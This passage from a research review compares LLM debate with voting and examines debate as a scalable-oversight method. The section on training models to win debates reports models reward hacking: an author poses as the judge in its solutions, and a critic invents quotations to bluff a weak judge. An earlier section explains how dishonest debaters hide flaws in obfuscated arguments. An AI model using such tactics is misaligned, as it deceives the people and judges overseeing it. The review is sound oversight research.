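Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next step equals its present value. In a particular debate, the share can still rise to 8/15 (0.53) if four of the five answers happen to be right, or fall to 4/15 (0.27) if none are. But over many debates the rises and falls cancel, so more rounds bring no average gain.

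Voting has a different effect because it selects the most common answer. In this example, the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and each wrong one has 0.3, so the right one will almost certainly win if the system collects enough independent answers. Choi and colleagues prove that the vote's chance of success approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, provided that the right answer is the single most likely one. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, extra voters make the vote more likely to be wrong.

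Voting relies on the models making independent mistakes, and discussion reduces that independence. Once the models have read the same answers, their bags have changed in the same direction and they tend to make the same mistakes. A vote then corrects fewer of them. This may be why the teams in the table lost accuracy even though the average accuracy of the individual models stayed roughly level from round to round, as the theory predicts.

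The proof assumes that the answers a model reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. This holds for identical copies that all read one another. Choi and colleagues also prove a version for mixed teams, in which a measure of the group's collective belief stays level. The proof also assumes, more questionably, that a model counts answers without weighing the reasons for them. In the bag model, a sound derivation of £96 and a muddled argument for £100 each add one counter. If models can tell good reasons from bad ones, the right answer gains more than its share of counters and the proof no longer applies.

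Choi and colleagues measured how much such a preference could help. They altered the debate so that any model that reached the right answer kept it. After five rounds, Qwen's average was 83 per cent, compared with 77 for the vote. This version isn't usable in practice because it requires knowing the right answer, although a sound checker could replace that knowledge where one exists. They also tried a substitute in which models favoured the majority's answer from the previous round. Its averages, between 74 and 76 per cent, were better than ordinary debate's but never beat the vote.

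### Tests with equal budgets

Choi and colleagues gave debate more computation than the vote in their comparison, and later studies tried to give both the same amount. Ferreira and colleagues ran 23 open models, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, on 100 problems from each of four tests. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the researchers compared the result with a vote on nine independent answers. In a fifth task, the models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists, and three other language models checked each claim against a reference article.

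| Task | One answer (%) | Debate (%) | Nine independent answers (%) | Debate with personas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Biographies (share of checkable claims supported) | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 | 51.8 |

Debate scored 3 to 7 points higher than a single answer on the scored tests, excluding arithmetic, where most models had little room to improve. Compared with nine votes, debate tied on three tests and lost by 2.3 points on common sense. Debate and voting generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the models had to read one another's answers.

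In this study, only the biography task was scored on prose instead of a final answer, so it is the closest to checking explanations. Models that read one another's drafts wrote barely more accurate biographies than a model working alone. Nine independent biographies, which the judges assessed together, scored much higher. However, the scores depended heavily on which developer's model was the judge, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

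The personas made things worse. To find out why, Ferreira and colleagues tested teams ranging from three nearly identical personas to three very different ones. The nearly identical teams lost the most, up to 7.3 points on common sense, and the more varied teams recovered part of the loss, so variety itself did no harm. Playing a role seems to worsen the performance of small models, and the loss was smaller in stronger ones. Choi and colleagues got a better result when they matched the roles to the subject. On medical questions, a team that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" reached 84.2 per cent after debate, compared with 82.4 per cent for a vote among the same roles.

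Debate also failed to beat voting when teams mixed model families. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each debate with nine votes from the same three models. Voting averaged 89.4 per cent and debate 88.4. In the 19 cases mentioned earlier, where weaker teams far outperformed their best member, debate added 13.5 points and voting added 16.4. The models did differ in what they could answer correctly, and voting was enough to combine their strengths. Larger teams of four different models did about as well with debate as with voting.

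Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 per cent after the models read one another's answers once, then stayed level through five rounds.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used a different control. They gave ten copies of a model the same problem and three rounds to solve it. In the debate, each copy received its own last answer and those of the other nine, while in "isolated self-correction" it received only its own. In a third version, it received other copies' reasoning about unrelated problems. All three versions ended with a vote, so self-correction here combines ten separate attempts at revision, unlike Self-Refine, in which one model checks itself.

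| Test and model | One answer (%) | Debate (%) | Unrelated reasoning (%) | Revising alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Hard arithmetic problems, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Hard arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Hard academic questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Hard academic questions, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
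| Hard academic questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Revising alone beat debate in every row, although the differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance. Qwen even did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading its peers' work on the problem it was solving, perhaps because the unrelated texts contained useful examples of arithmetic.

Ministral had by far the most extreme result, scoring 20.7 per cent on arithmetic when its copies debated and 48.3 per cent when they revised alone. After reading their peers' responses, copies that had the right answer abandoned it 70 per cent of the time, while copies with a wrong answer corrected it only 10.7 per cent of the time. There were 100 attempts in which the copies that revised alone ended with the right answer and the debating team did not. At least one debater had started with the right answer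 in 96 of these attempts, and a majority had in 56.

On arithmetic, the other two models instead agreed too much. After debate, an average of 83.5 per cent of Qwen's copies gave the same answer, compared with 73.0 per cent when they revised alone. Reading two peers' responses produced almost as much conformity as reading nine. The models' stated confidence didn't help in deciding which answers to trust. Before the discussion, more than three-quarters of all confidence ratings were 100 out of 100, and wrong answers were rated nearly as high as right ones.

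Limits on length can distort such comparisons. Bertalanič and Fortuna first capped each reply to the academic questions at 350 tokens. Ministral wrote longer replies after reading its peers' answers, and by the last round of debate 82 per cent of its replies were cut off before stating an answer. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the gap between debate and revising alone shrank from 26.3 points to 3.3. They kept the lower cap for the arithmetic test, but less than 1 per cent of replies there lacked a usable answer, so cut-off replies don't explain the 20.7 per cent.

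Ferreira and colleagues found a similar problem with the transcript, which can grow longer than a model can read. When this happened, some models returned nothing, and the scoring counted this as a wrong answer. In their main comparison, debate appeared to lose to voting by 1.84 points before they corrected this error, and the gap was 0.06 afterwards. Earlier studies that found debate harmful may contain the same error.

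*Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect voting to beat debate at a fixed token budget. In a team of *n* models with messages of *m* tokens, each debater uses (*n* − 1)*m* tokens to read the others' messages, or 1,200 tokens for five models and 300-token messages. A voter can use those tokens for its own reasoning. If longer reasoning makes a model more accurate, voters do at least as well as debaters, unless the messages contain something that lets the reader go beyond what it could work out alone.

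Other equal-budget tests have had mixed results. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation that matched queries, tokens and money, in which voting could beat more complex strategies and debate sometimes got worse. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites a study of cost-efficient multi-agent reasoning by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), in which debate or a similar method of combining answers did better at some budgets and voting did better at others.

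These tests mostly used small models because, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, the strongest ones already solve nearly all of these problems, leaving little for debate to improve. Stronger models may be better at using criticism, but there was no sign of this in Qwen2.5 32B, the one larger model that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried. On the arithmetic problems, it scored 58.6 per cent with debate and 63.0 per cent when its copies revised their answers alone.

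Debate is also supposed to show which sentence of an explanation is wrong, which a vote can't do because it counts only final answers. Nine models may agree on £96 but give nine different explanations, some of them bad, and the vote doesn't help anyone choose between them. Apart from the biographies, the studies above don't measure whether discussion improves the explanation.

### When a minority has the right answer

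Zhao and colleagues accept that debate often fails to beat voting. They argue that for it to succeed, at least one model must propose the right answer, and the others must recognise that it is right even though most of them started with a different one. Debate could work on the coat problem, where £96 got one vote and £100 got two.

Questions fall into three groups according to the models' first answers. In the first group, the vote is already right, so debate can only make the result worse. In the second, the vote is wrong but at least one model is right, so debate could recover the correct answer. In the third, no model is right, so debate would have to produce a new answer.

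In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the models' vote is right on 70, only a minority of the models is right on another 15, and no model is right on the remaining 15.

| First answers | Questions | Effect of the debate | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote right | 70 | Loses 5% | −3.5 |
| Vote wrong, at least one model right | 15 | Recovers 40% | +6 |
| No model right | 15 | Gains 5% | +0.75 |
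| All | 100 | | +3.25 |

The debate therefore raises accuracy from 70 to 73.25 per cent. In symbols, if *h* is the share of questions with a correct minority, *n* the share where no model is right and *v* the share where the vote is right, then

gain = *h* × (recovery rate) + *n* × (new-answer rate) − *v* × (loss rate).

This calculation is the same as the one for the repair loop in the first section, with the vote in place of the first draft. The result is just as sensitive to how often correct answers are spoiled. If the debate spoiled 10 per cent of the correct votes instead of 5, it would lose 7 answers and gain 6.75. At a loss rate of 5 per cent, it would break even only if it recovered at least 18 per cent of the cases where a minority had the correct answer.

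Zhao and colleagues measured these rates for four copies of Qwen3 4B on five tests. On average, the vote was right on 75.7 per cent of questions, and another 7.4 per cent had a correct answer that the vote missed. Debate recovered 53 per cent of those, gained 10 per cent of the questions that no model had got right, and spoiled 5 per cent of the right votes. The net gain was 2.3 points. (The rates are averages over the five tests, so they don't multiply out exactly.)

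To explain how a minority can win, they extend the bag of counters. A model still adds one counter for each answer it reads, but it also adds counters for the evidence supporting an answer. The right answer's share of the bag rises only if its share of these extra counters is larger than its current share of the bag, which was 0.4 in the earlier example. If the evidence adds five counters and three go to the right answer, its share becomes 9/20, or 0.45. If only two do, its share stays at 0.4, as it would in a debate without evidence. In the coat example, £96 starts one counter behind, so if the models had no initial leaning, the reason for £96 would have to add more than one counter.

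Zhao and colleagues then tested whether models respond to reasons. They took debates that contained both right and wrong first answers, removed every stated answer from one model's correct reasoning and another's wrong reasoning, and matched the two texts in length. On both sets of questions, Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 7B moved further towards the right answer after reading the correct reasoning than after reading the wrong reasoning. This contradicts the assumption that debaters only count answers, and is probably the best evidence that criticism between models can do something a vote can't.

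In a second experiment, the models' average accuracy rose from 32.5 to 65.5 per cent after three short messages supporting the right answer. OLMo gained more than 50 points and Qwen at most 14. This result is harder to interpret, because a model this easy to persuade might move just as readily towards a wrong answer if the messages supported it.

In the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues compared debate among four models with voting (20 votes), giving both methods similar budgets. Debate scored higher on average across eight sets of questions, with 74.8 per cent against 71.6 per cent for voting when using Qwen, and 60.1 per cent against 58.2 per cent when using OLMo.

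Most of debate's advantage over voting with Qwen comes from one set of 60 moral questions, where debate scored 50 per cent and voting 30. Without that set, debate averages 78.3 per cent and voting 77.5. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the debates five times, the average on the moral questions was 68 per cent, so those scores vary a great deal between runs. They did not repeat the vote. With OLMo, debate scored lower than voting on both sets of maths problems but 10 points higher on accounting, a difference of six questions. These results are encouraging for debate, but they don't outweigh the 23-model study.

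Another comparison separates the effect of the debate from the effect of how the system picks its final answer. Having a judge model settle ties among the first answers raised accuracy only from 76.1 to 76.5 per cent. The same procedure gave 78.5 per cent after three rounds of debate. The debate therefore added about two points, although this baseline is a vote among four answers rather than twenty.

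A team can also be chosen so that a minority of its models has the right answer on more questions. Zhao and colleagues made several hundred slightly altered copies of each model by adding random noise to its weights. They then picked four copies that tended to get different questions right, rather than the four best. Across five runs, these teams beat ordinary debate by 1.0 to 2.0 points.

Discussion gradually reduces this variety. Before the debate, 66 per cent of teams were unanimous and 84 per cent included at least one right answer. After five rounds, 96 per cent were unanimous and only 79 per cent included a right answer. Some correct minorities had persuaded their teams, but others had abandoned their right answers. A correct minority doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy. On one set of maths problems, all four kinds of OLMo team had right answers that the vote missed on 3 to 6 per cent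 of questions, yet every team became less accurate.

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, found cases that fit this account less well. They compared a vote among three answers with a two-model debate on 300 questions that require several facts. With Llama 3.1 8B, debate corrected 47 wrong votes and changed 37 right ones to wrong answers, which raised accuracy from 40.3 to 43.7 per cent. Both methods had the same limit on generated text, but debate used far more of it, so this small gain may come from extra computation.

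On 17 of the 47 questions that debate corrected, the three votes had been unanimous and so showed no sign of a correct minority. The paper gives the unanimous share as 66 per cent, but by its own counts that is the share in which at least two votes agreed. The debaters wrote their own opening answers, so one of them may have started with the correct answer, or the discussion may have led to an answer that none of them started with.

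Disagreement among the three votes was a better guide to when debate is safe. When all three differed, debate corrected 16 answers and introduced 2 errors, compared with 17 corrections and 18 new errors when they were unanimous. The pattern was similar but weaker with Ministral. A system could therefore hold a debate only when all three votes differ, but it would miss many errors that debate can fix, including confident ones.

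### Disagreement without a change of answer

A critic can object strongly without changing any model's answer. Qian gave committees of two or three models 50 multiple-choice questions about political and social issues. Each committee consisted of copies of one model, three versions of GPT-5.6, or a mix of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8 27B and Inkling. Before each reply, the system told the model to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

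The instruction strongly affected what the models wrote. They reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of friendly replies, depending on the committee, but in only 10 to 19 per cent of hostile ones. But their positions hardly changed. Qian found that a model's first and last choices were the same in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of cases.

These questions have no right answers, so Qian did not measure accuracy, and a model that keeps its opinion has not necessarily ignored a good argument. The result also doesn't apply to factual questions. In Hu and colleagues' debates with Llama, at least one model changed its position two-thirds of the time. But Qian's result shows that the amount of disagreement in a transcript is a poor measure of how much the debate achieved, especially if the models were prompted to disagree.

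Criticism sometimes made a model less sure of its reasons without changing its answer. Qian asked the two open models in the mixed committees to rate their own earlier arguments after a peer had criticised them. Qwen's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, though it usually kept its answer. Inkling's most likely rating rarely changed.

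## Two models arguing before a weaker judge

Judged debate is meant to let a judge supervise work that the judge could not assess alone, whereas in peer debate all the models answer the same question and a vote usually combines their answers. Suppose a model writes a large change to a program, and nobody has time to read all of it. A second model looks for faults, the first defends its work, and the judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which of them is right. Developers can use that decision to accept or reject the work, or as the reward when they train the models. Judged debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

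### Why a lie should be hard to defend

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Their central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice had a better objection to Bali, she would have used it, so a short exchange between strong debaters is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

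Their example of counting prime numbers shows how this could work on a problem too big for the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. The judge can't count them all but can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 15 and 10, so she must overstate at least one. She claims 15 and 11. Bob picks the upper half, Alice has to split her 11 in the same way, and Bob again picks the part with the false count. After seven splits, Alice is left claiming that one particular number, such as 99, is prime. The judge divides 99 by 3, and Alice loses. A debate over the primes up to a million would need only about 20 splits.

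Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued about which digit an image showed. They revealed one pixel at a time to a simple judge, and could choose misleading pixels but not invent any. With six pixels revealed, the debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

A judge can treat a critique as a pointer to something it can check, or accept it as testimony, on the critic's word. The debate about primes ends in a pointer, since the judge can test 99. Bob's statement about the passport service is testimony unless the judge looks it up. In the coat example from the first section, "the reduction applies to the raised price" is a pointer because the judge can redo the multiplication, but a critic who says only "this explanation is wrong" is giving testimony.

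*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a code review in which the reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model that wrote the code defends it by tracing the function step by step, and the reviewer then disputes one step, which calls a software library. By the end, they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

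### Hiding the flaw in a long argument

In the debate about primes, Bob knew the true count for every part of the range. If he had known only that 26 was wrong, he would have had to guess which half contained the error at each split. The chance of guessing correctly seven times in a row is 1 in 128, so he would almost never expose Alice's error.

Barnes and Christiano met this problem when they ran debates about physics questions with people as both debaters and judges. In *Debate update*, they report that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends it with another claim of the same kind, and so on. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending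 something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. If the judge checks a few steps at random, nearly all will be right in both cases. The judge can't reject long, complicated arguments either, because the honest ones in these debates were also long and complicated.

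The original theory avoided this difficulty by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so Bob could always find the false half. Real debaters may recognise a wrong answer from experience without being able to find the flawed step in their opponent's argument for it.

### Weaker models as judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested both with weaker models as judges and reported results that were hard to interpret. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate had done best in earlier studies when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. The gains were smaller or absent when the judge could see everything, which suggests that part of the benefit came from supplying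 missing evidence.

In their own experiments, the judge sees everything. A strong model solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. The two sides may exchange further messages before a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the model that wrote the solution defends it and there is no critic.

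*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems. The scores below are macro-F1 scores, which average how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60 per cent of the solutions were right, a judge that accepted everything would have an accuracy of 60 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

| Task, debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and author's defence | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
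|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss 120B and 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
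| Maths, gpt-oss 120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes for debate over consultancy: both logic rows, the stronger Qwen pair on code and maths, and gpt-oss on maths. In the three successes that the paper covers, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed the share of correct solutions it rejected. The first critique produced all of the gain, even when the debate ran for more rounds. On code, a second consultant that used as much computation as a critic did not close the gap with debate.

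The two maths successes look weaker when debate is compared with showing the judge the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge did as well with the solution alone (0.750) as with a debate (0.746). Debate beat consultancy for this judge only because hearing the author's defence had made it worse. For the stronger Qwen pair, debate's gain is about 15 points over consultancy but only 5 over the solution alone. On logic and code, the successful pairs beat both baselines by wide margins.

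Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps once the judge's ability is above a threshold that depends on the subject. The weakest judge, Qwen3 4B, did not benefit on either subject, and the gpt-oss judge did not benefit on code. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found a related pattern on questions about common misconceptions, where the judge's success rose with its general ability while the debaters' performance stayed constant.

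In a comment on the post, the researcher Julian Michael objected that this critic can agree with the solution, so the set-up is closer to an improved grader than to a debate between opponents. It therefore can't test whether lies are harder to defend than to refute. He also pointed out that macro-F1 can favour judges whose verdicts are more evenly divided. Elasky and colleagues replied with the gains in plain accuracy, which were 2.5 to 10.9 points for the five successes.

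### Checking the critic or believing it

To see how the judges used the critiques, Elasky and colleagues reviewed a set of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had worked through the problem itself. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge did so in 78 to 100 per cent of the verdicts reviewed, depending on the pair and the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one, where it mostly summarised the critique. Qwen3 4B showed a smaller drop.

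Elasky and colleagues infer that debate works when the judge treats the critique as a pointer, but their data don't establish this. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the critique could offer little help however the judge used it.

A second set of figures suggests that even the successful judges relied heavily on testimony. The table gives the judge's recall, the share of each kind of solution that the judge labels correctly.

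| Debater and judge, code | Recall when the critic is right | Recall when the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The biggest drop was for the stronger Qwen pair, whose judge had worked through the problem in 98 per cent of the reviewed debates. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because the critic is more likely to be wrong on hard problems. But the successful judges also scored within 3 points of their critics, and a judge that checked each objection should sometimes catch the critic's mistakes and score well above it. In the post, Elasky and colleagues say the judge is probably "just rubber stamping", even though the prompt told it to check the solution for itself. A judge may also write out a derivation that has little effect on its verdict, as the first section explained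 for explanations in general.

Accepting the critic's claims without checking them can still raise accuracy if the critic knows more than the judge. But the judge then adopts the critic's errors too, and has no protection against deliberately misleading claims.

Giving the debaters a different task can produce more pointers. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the models work together to find where they disagree and examine the evidence for the conflicting claims. They reach agreement or isolate the point on which the rest of the dispute depends. Non-expert models judged correctly 62.1 per cent of the time with this method and 49.2 per cent with standard debate. The result fits the idea that a judge does better with one specific point to settle, although the models' willingness to agree may also have helped. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine debate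 without this structure in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. About half the participants started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each person chose between two statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

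In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, or from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. In the consultancy group, where one model argued for an answer, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Only the debate group improved, but it also started 10 points lower. The final scores differ by about 9 points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size.

Combining several people's judgements helped. The accuracy of a confidence-weighted vote rose from 45.8 per cent before the debates to 65.3 per cent after them. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. Confident judgements were also more accurate. After the debate, people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 for roughly one in four judgements, and 75 per cent of these were right.

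The results for model judges were mixed:

| Judge, with no added beliefs | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. The comparison with people is uneven, because most of these models already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic. Among judges with false beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. A model that keeps a false belief in this test may be following its instructions, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it judges an argument. The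 study gives good reason to doubt that a weak model can replace a human judge, but its evidence does not fully support its title.

Presentation can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged a debate between two models about a detective story. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as professional jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues kept only the debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one model judge, so a typical attempt might have less effect.

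Their study also offers some evidence about pointers. Of the 369 participants, 242 explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. A judge can test both accusations against physical evidence, while a suspect's apparent motive depends more on how a debater tells the story. But the study used only four stories, and some may have had clearer physical evidence and been easier to solve. Nobody told participants what to focus on, so the study doesn't show that directing judges to physical evidence would make them more accurate.

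Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order was fixed for each story, so this gap may also reflect differences between the stories.

### Training models to win debates

The debaters in these experiments were not trained to persuade the judge. A model that is trained to do so may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model's verdicts provide the reward. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the debate version, Gemini 2.5 Flash played both author and critic.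 The author's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the remainder.

Without a critic, the author learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it was adding comments to its solutions about 90 per cent of the time, written as if they came from the judge or a critic. Its reward went up while its accuracy fell. With a critic, this behaviour did not develop, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 without. Training with an answer key reached 77.3, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap.

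The critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing very long messages. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, training by debate will probably lead models to exploit the judge.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began to bluff, inventing quotations from the author's solution or falsely claiming that the author had misread the problem. The judge often took the critic's word, even though it had the solution and could have looked for the quotations. When the author could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and its accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with one critique.

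This may explain why further rounds added nothing for Elasky and colleagues. Nothing rewarded their critic for inventing faults, so a reply had little to correct. Replies become more useful once training rewards a critic for winning.

The judge in this experiment decides whether the final answer is right, so a critic can identify a bad step and still lose. This setup has the same weakness for improving explanations as the final-answer rewards in the physics experiments.

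### Making the author find the fault

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which addresses obfuscated arguments by changing who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a fault, Bob wins.

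Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps that must all be right, and one is wrong, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each step a 99 per cent probability of being right. Alice can't reliably show that any of these figures is mistaken, because 99 per cent is correct given what either debater knows. She loses here, whereas in the original form of debate she would have won because Bob couldn't find the error.

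An honest Alice with a correct argument of 100 steps would face the same difficulty, since a small doubt about each step would undermine the conclusion. The protocol therefore guarantees her a win only if she can find a stable argument, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities. For a piece of code, she might supply many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one test doesn't undermine the case for the code. Correct claims that have only fragile arguments lose, which is a drawback but safer than accepting false claims.

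Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using not much more computation than she does. Their first version had an error in the definition of stability, which they corrected in a July 2026 revision.

The proof shows that a good strategy exists for Bob, but training still has to find it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models in the two roles on reasoning tasks with long texts, matching the rewards to the theory as closely as they could. The models nevertheless settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or into exchanges that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives were right in theory but that training did not produce the intended behaviour.

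Part of the difficulty may be that Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, which changes during training. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol without this dependence. Alice again breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one of the smaller claims to dispute.

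For example, Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support an assumption, and says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of finding one of those. Ten picks would give him a chance of about 95 per cent. If Alice had instead said that exactly 50 papers supported the assumption, being wrong about a single paper would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can object that her argument is too sensitive.

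The disputed claim about a paper may itself need to be split into smaller claims. If every claim splits into 99, there are about 970,000 after three levels. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each level, he reaches a false final claim in one debate out of 64 on average, so a few hundred debates would almost certainly expose the lie. In each debate, the judge has to check only the final claim that Bob's challenges lead to.

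Honesty is the best strategy for each debater in this protocol, whatever the other one does. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Li and colleagues argue that such a strategy should be easier to learn in training. Guan and Hou's result is a reason to wait for an experiment before relying on this.

The new protocol handles exactly the same arguments as prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can need substantially less work if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it uses people's verdicts but no knowledge of how they reach them. Extending debate to more fragile arguments would require assumptions about how people judge.

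## Tool checks and model critics tested side by side

Researchers can compare tools and critics by giving both the same drafts and counting the correct final answers. Most such experiments run the same repair loop with and without a tool, so the critic is usually the model that wrote the draft, which is probably the weakest form of model critique. Much of the evidence for tools still comes from early tests in 2023 and 2024, which used models that are now long out of date.

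### CRITIC with and without its tools

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which a model checks its own answer with a tool. After the model answers, a prompt asks, "What's the problem with the above answer?" For a factual question, the model writes a Google query and reads a short extract from the top result. For a maths problem, the answer is a Python program, and an interpreter runs it and returns the result or an error message. The model then critiques its answer. If it finds no fault, the loop stops. Otherwise, the model rewrites the answer and checks it again, up to three times for factual questions and four for maths.

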